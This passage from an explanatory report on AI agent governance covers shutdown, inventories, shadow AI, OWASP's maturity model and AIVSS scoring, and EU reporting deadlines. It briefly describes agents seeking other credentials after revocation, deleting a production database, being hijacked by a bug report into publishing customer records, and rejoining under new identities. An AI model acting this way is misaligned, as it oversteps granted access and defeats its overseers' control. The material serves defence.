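A company also has to decide what the host does if the guardian doesn't answer. Blocking the action, which engineers call failing closed, is safer for a deployment or a deletion, but it could stop all work during an outage. Microsoft takes this approach in its Agent Control Specification, a separate project with the same initials.

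### Shutting an agent down

When something goes wrong, the company has to stop the agent's process, revoke its tokens and undo its changes. No step replaces the other two. Stopping the process prevents the agent from taking further actions, but its tokens still work and any customer records it made public are still public. Revoking the tokens ends its access to GitHub but doesn't undo the changes it already made.

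The company should usually stop the agent's process before revoking its tokens. If it revokes a token while the agent is running, the agent may react to the error by looking for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did. The company also has to stop any scripts, scheduled jobs and helper agents that the agent started, since these can continue without it.

The company should revoke the agent's tokens within seconds of stopping it. The broker must stop issuing the agent new tokens before the company cancels the old ones, or a helper that is still running could request replacements. The company must also replace any other credential that the agent could read. If the logs suggest that a thief is using the token, the company should revoke it before stopping the agent.

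The company should undo the changes last, after all of those credentials have stopped working. Before restoring anything, it should save the logs, the agent's memory and the altered files for the investigator. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also leave a database partly changed, and the log shows which steps had finished. The company cannot reverse some effects, such as an attacker's earlier download of any of the 500 records.

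The agent may repeat its behaviour after a restart if the cause remains. If an agent's memory contains suspicious entries, OWASP recommends restoring it to an earlier, validated state. The company also has to remove the customer's bug report from the queue, or the restarted agent could open it again. OWASP advises watching for attempts by a deliberately malicious agent to rejoin under a different identity.

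Shutdown is too slow to prevent some accidents, such as the nine-second PocketOS deletion. It is more useful against an agent that makes one bad change after another, or a hijacked agent that copies records gradually. The Microsoft specification says that a "critical" event should halt the agent. If the halt is automatic, nobody has to read the alert first.

The shutdown switch, like the log, must be outside the agent's permissions. The company should test it on a copy of the system by starting a long task, pressing the switch and then trying every token the agent had received. If any token still works an hour later, the company needs shorter token lifetimes or a way to block the account behind it.

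## Ownership, inventory and reporting duties

The company can only shut down an agent it knows about. Suppose the senior developer who set up the coding agent leaves in March. The agent keeps fixing bugs, and nobody else knows that it can read the customer database. When it starts behaving oddly in June, the engineer on call can't tell whether stopping it would break something. A narrower token would reduce the possible damage, but the engineer still wouldn't know who should decide whether to stop the agent. Governance ensures that someone knows which agents exist, who owns each one, what it can access and who can retire it.

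### What an inventory records

After the changes described so far, the coding agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named engineering manager, with a deputy |
| Purpose | Fixing bugs in 12 repositories |
| Access | Code in those repositories, with no customer data and no direct deployment |
| Credentials | Short-lived tokens from the broker, under the agent's own identity |
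| Parts | The model, the harness and each MCP server, with their suppliers |
| Who can stop it | The owner, the deputy and the engineer on call |
| Next review | 1 March, or earlier if anyone adds a tool |

The owner needs the authority to restrict the agent or switch it off. Without that, the company has only chosen someone to blame.

An inventory is out of date as soon as someone starts another agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends keeping a trusted registry and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. If a company's registry lists 30 agents, its logs show 34 running, and 27 appear in both, then seven agents are running without an entry. The three that have an entry but aren't running may still have working credentials that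 an attacker could use.

The guidance also advises denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. This stops an unregistered agent with its own key, but not one that uses an employee's login.

### Shadow AI

Shadow AI is AI that people use for work without their organisation's knowledge or approval. For example, a salesperson can connect a free assistant to the company's customer records in two minutes, and may then forget that the assistant still has access.

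Help Net Security reports that almost every organisation OWASP's contributors examined had shadow AI. It also cites IBM's figure that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting it, and having a policy doesn't guarantee that anyone carries out the checks. To find shadow AI, the invented company could start with the list of outside applications that employees have approved through OAuth, then check its GitHub tokens and its bills from model providers. These checks would still miss an employee who pastes customer records into a personal account at home.

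Strict bans can make shadow AI harder to find, because employees who expect punishment will hide what they use. Sotiropoulos made a similar point at the launch of OWASP's June report, saying that "people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability". Employers would probably find more agents by offering a short registration form and a quick answer than by threatening punishment.

### OWASP's maturity model

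OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* contains a model for checking whether a company's governance is adequate for the agents it runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* lists six types of deployment:

| Type | Description |
|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI |
| AT1 | An assistant inside a vendor's product, which the vendor fully controls |
| AT2 | An AI platform that uses the company's data but can't run arbitrary code |
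| AT3 | An agent that an employee sets up without writing code, and that acts on real data |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges |
| AT5 | An agent the company built, whose identity, tools and boundaries it controls |

The types aren't numbered in order of danger. An unapproved coding agent with a senior developer's token is AT0, but it could do far more harm than an AT5 agent that only reads a public price list.

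The magazine lists four levels of governance. At Level 0, the company doesn't recognise that agents pose distinct risks. At Level 1, it runs pilot projects without clear limits. At Level 2, it adds formal policies, a named owner and mandatory human approval for high-impact decisions, but monitors its agents only periodically. At Level 3, it monitors them continuously and uses software to enforce the policies.

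The coding agent is AT4. These are the main differences between governing it at Level 1 and at Level 3:

| | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Spread among several people | A named owner, as at Level 2 |
| Limits on the agent | Nobody has defined what it may decide alone | Its autonomy depends on the risk of the task |
| Policy | A general AI policy that people have to remember | Rules that software checks and enforces |
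| Monitoring | Occasional attack tests | Live dashboards that show unusual behaviour |
| Stopping it | Staff improvise | A switch that pauses its autonomy |

At Level 1, if the customer's bug report hijacked the agent, the company might first learn from an outsider that the records had been published. At Level 3, a rule should block the upload, and the attempt should appear on a dashboard.

Fogel, who co-led the report, presented the model as a grid with green, yellow and red cells, where red means governance is too weak for the deployment. A company in a red cell can either add controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the company's existing controls are enough. The second option is often quicker. The invented company could remove the database tool and the deployment role in an afternoon, whereas live monitoring might take months to build.

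In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme objects that the model leaves out who validated a company's claim to a level. This is a serious weakness because a team can easily give itself credit for a shutdown switch nobody has tested. A company could check with little effort by choosing a registered agent at random and asking its owner to stop a test copy within ten minutes.

### Scoring a weakness with AIVSS

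A company with 30 agents also has to decide which weaknesses to fix first. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agent vulnerabilities, rates each one from 0 to 10. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026.

The calculation starts with the weakness's severity under CVSS 4.0, the standard scale for ordinary software flaws. An assessor then rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1:

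- how far it acts without approval
- how powerful its tools are
- how far ordinary language controls it
- how far it relies on context
- how unpredictable it is
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- whether it keeps memory between sessions
- whether it can change identity
- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself.

If C is the CVSS score and F the sum of the ten ratings, then

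uplift = (10 − C) × (F ÷ 10) × T

score = (C + uplift) × M.

T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if nobody is known to have done either. M is 1 if the company has weak or no protection, 0.83 if it has partial protection, and 0.67 if it has strong protection.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. The CVSS score is 8.7, the ten ratings add up to 8, T is 0.97 and M is 1. The uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.0, so the final score is 9.7, which is in the Critical range of 9.0 and above.

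Suppose the company then requires a person to approve everything this agent does. If the assessor records the change under autonomy, that rating falls from 1 to 0 and the score drops only to 9.6. If the assessor leaves the autonomy rating at 1 and counts the approval as strong protection, the score drops to 6.5, which is Medium. The choice of M can therefore affect the score far more than all ten ratings together. Strong protection sets M to 0.67, which limits any score to 6.7, so an assessor who is too generous can rate the worst possible weakness as Medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their protections work.

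OWASP warns against averaging scores or reading much into small differences, so scores of 9.4 and 9.7 should get the same priority. All ten of its worked examples are rated High or Critical, partly because they assume no protection. A company that copied this assumption would learn little about what to fix first.

The formula also has no term for the amount of data at stake, so the retained credentials could score 9.7 whether they gave access to 500 customer records or five million. The formula is awkward to apply to accidents too, because T measures attackers' progress and the PocketOS deletion involved no attacker.

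AIVSS is more useful when the underlying flaw looks minor. In another example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal, and the score rises from 2.1 under CVSS to 7.1 under AIVSS. In such cases, most of the risk comes from what the agent is allowed to do and remember, so OWASP advises restricting the agent before fixing the flaw.

OWASP suggests that a committee use the scores to class each agent as high, moderate or low risk, which determines how much testing it needs before release. A senior board would decide which kinds of agent the company allows. In a small company, two people could do both jobs, as long as they reassess an agent whenever it gets a new tool, model or memory store.

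### The Five Eyes guidance

NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published on 1 May 2026, recommends most of the same technical controls as OWASP, including a separate identity for each agent, least privilege, short-lived credentials and human approval for high-impact actions. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, finds the same themes in both and combines them into one set of controls.

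The agencies recommend OWASP's GenAI Security Project as a source for threat modelling. They also warn that existing frameworks, including OWASP's 2025 LLM list, focus on language models and may miss threats specific to agents. The warning is a little unfair to OWASP, which had published its agentic Top 10 five months earlier, and the agencies include that list in their further reading.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are much more cautious about where companies should use agents. They say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give it broad access. They suggest that companies first consider whether a simpler tool would do, or whether a low-value process could be dropped. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want companies to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In August 2026,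 after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

Under OWASP's maturity model, the coding agent could deploy software and read customer records if the company's governance were strong enough. The agencies advise against giving it that access at all. But the risk of a task depends partly on the agent's permissions. Fixing a date format is arguably low-risk if the agent's token covers only one repository and a human reviews the change, but not if the agent uses its original credentials. The company could therefore follow the stricter advice and still use the agent for most of its work.

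Neither document is legally binding, though a contract could require a company to follow either one. The agencies describe their guidance as general advice and accept no liability for it. It will probably influence government customers and operators of critical infrastructure more than OWASP's will. After an incident, a company that had ignored both documents might struggle to persuade a regulator that it had taken reasonable care.

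### Reporting deadlines

Help Net Security says OWASP tracks 42 regulatory instruments in 10 jurisdictions, and lists reporting deadlines from four laws. Two of these laws, New York's RAISE Act (72 hours) and California's SB 53 (15 days), concern developers of the most advanced models. The invented company only uses such a model, so European rules on security and personal data are more likely to affect it.

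| EU law | Who has to report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it |
| NIS2 | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure | An early warning 24 hours after learning of a significant incident |
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
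| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 hours after learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident |

Suppose the company finds the 500 customer records in its public repository at 10:00 on Monday. If NIS2 covers the company and the incident is significant, the early warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday. The GDPR report is due by 10:00 on Thursday. A bank that classed the incident as major at 14:00 on Monday would have to notify its regulator by 18:00 the same day.

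The newest duty is the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026. Constantin describes it as "aimed elsewhere", meaning that it doesn't focus on what agents are permitted to do. If an agent misuses a valid token, the manufacturer may have no product vulnerability to report.

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss and destruction, so a company may also have to report it when its agent deletes customer records by mistake. NIS2 requires a company to state in its early warning, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act. This can be hard to determine within a day when an agent is involved. An inventory saves time by showing who owns the agent and which data it could reach.

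In a February survey of 300 enterprise leaders by Arkose Labs, a fraud prevention company, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Stojan (2026) cites the survey in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*

### What the surveys count

Most figures on agent governance come from companies that sell security or management software. Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, covers one such report. The finding that organizations struggle to track AI would help Palo Alto Networks sell its cloud security products.

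In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and that 49% can audit every agent action. OWASP recommends automatic approval for low-risk actions, so the first figure isn't alarming by itself. But if both figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and can't audit everything they do. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act on its own.

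The incident figures vary because the surveys count different things:

- DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers research by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents.
- Cross (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes*, cites an October survey of 501 US IT and security professionals by IRONSCALES, an email security company. It found that most enterprises deploying agents had already had a security incident involving one.
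- Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey by EMA, an analyst firm. Acting out of scope could include opening one unnecessary file, which few companies would call a security incident.
- Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports that 95% of companies had "AI agent insider risk" in a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. A risk can exist without any harm having occurred.

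The headline numbers also say little about how dangerous a single agent is. If each agent had a 1% chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others, a company with 70 agents would have a

1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 51%

chance of at least one. About half of such companies would then report an incident, even though 99% of agents got through the year without one. A company deciding whether to add another agent needs the number of incidents per agent and how serious each one was.

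The Trellix survey also found that detection and response took 15 hours on average. That could leave time for a NIS2 early warning, but a hijacked agent could copy an entire customer database long before anyone stopped it.

### Whether OWASP's measures reduce incidents

These survey figures can't show whether following OWASP's advice works, because they don't compare companies that follow it with similar companies that don't. Some individual measures have better support. Progent greatly reduced successful attacks in tests, and separate databases would have prevented the Replit deletion. But neither example shows that a company has fewer incidents after it appoints owners, fills in a registry or moves from Level 1 to Level 3.

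OWASP was still waiting for data on how well protections work when it released AIVSS 0.8. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the limits of current tests make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security.

A fair study would follow similar companies for a year or more, count serious incidents per agent, and account for improvements in detection. A Level 0 company may report no incidents because it keeps few logs and is unaware of half its agents. If it then builds an inventory and starts monitoring, its recorded incidents will probably rise at first, even if its agents are doing less harm.
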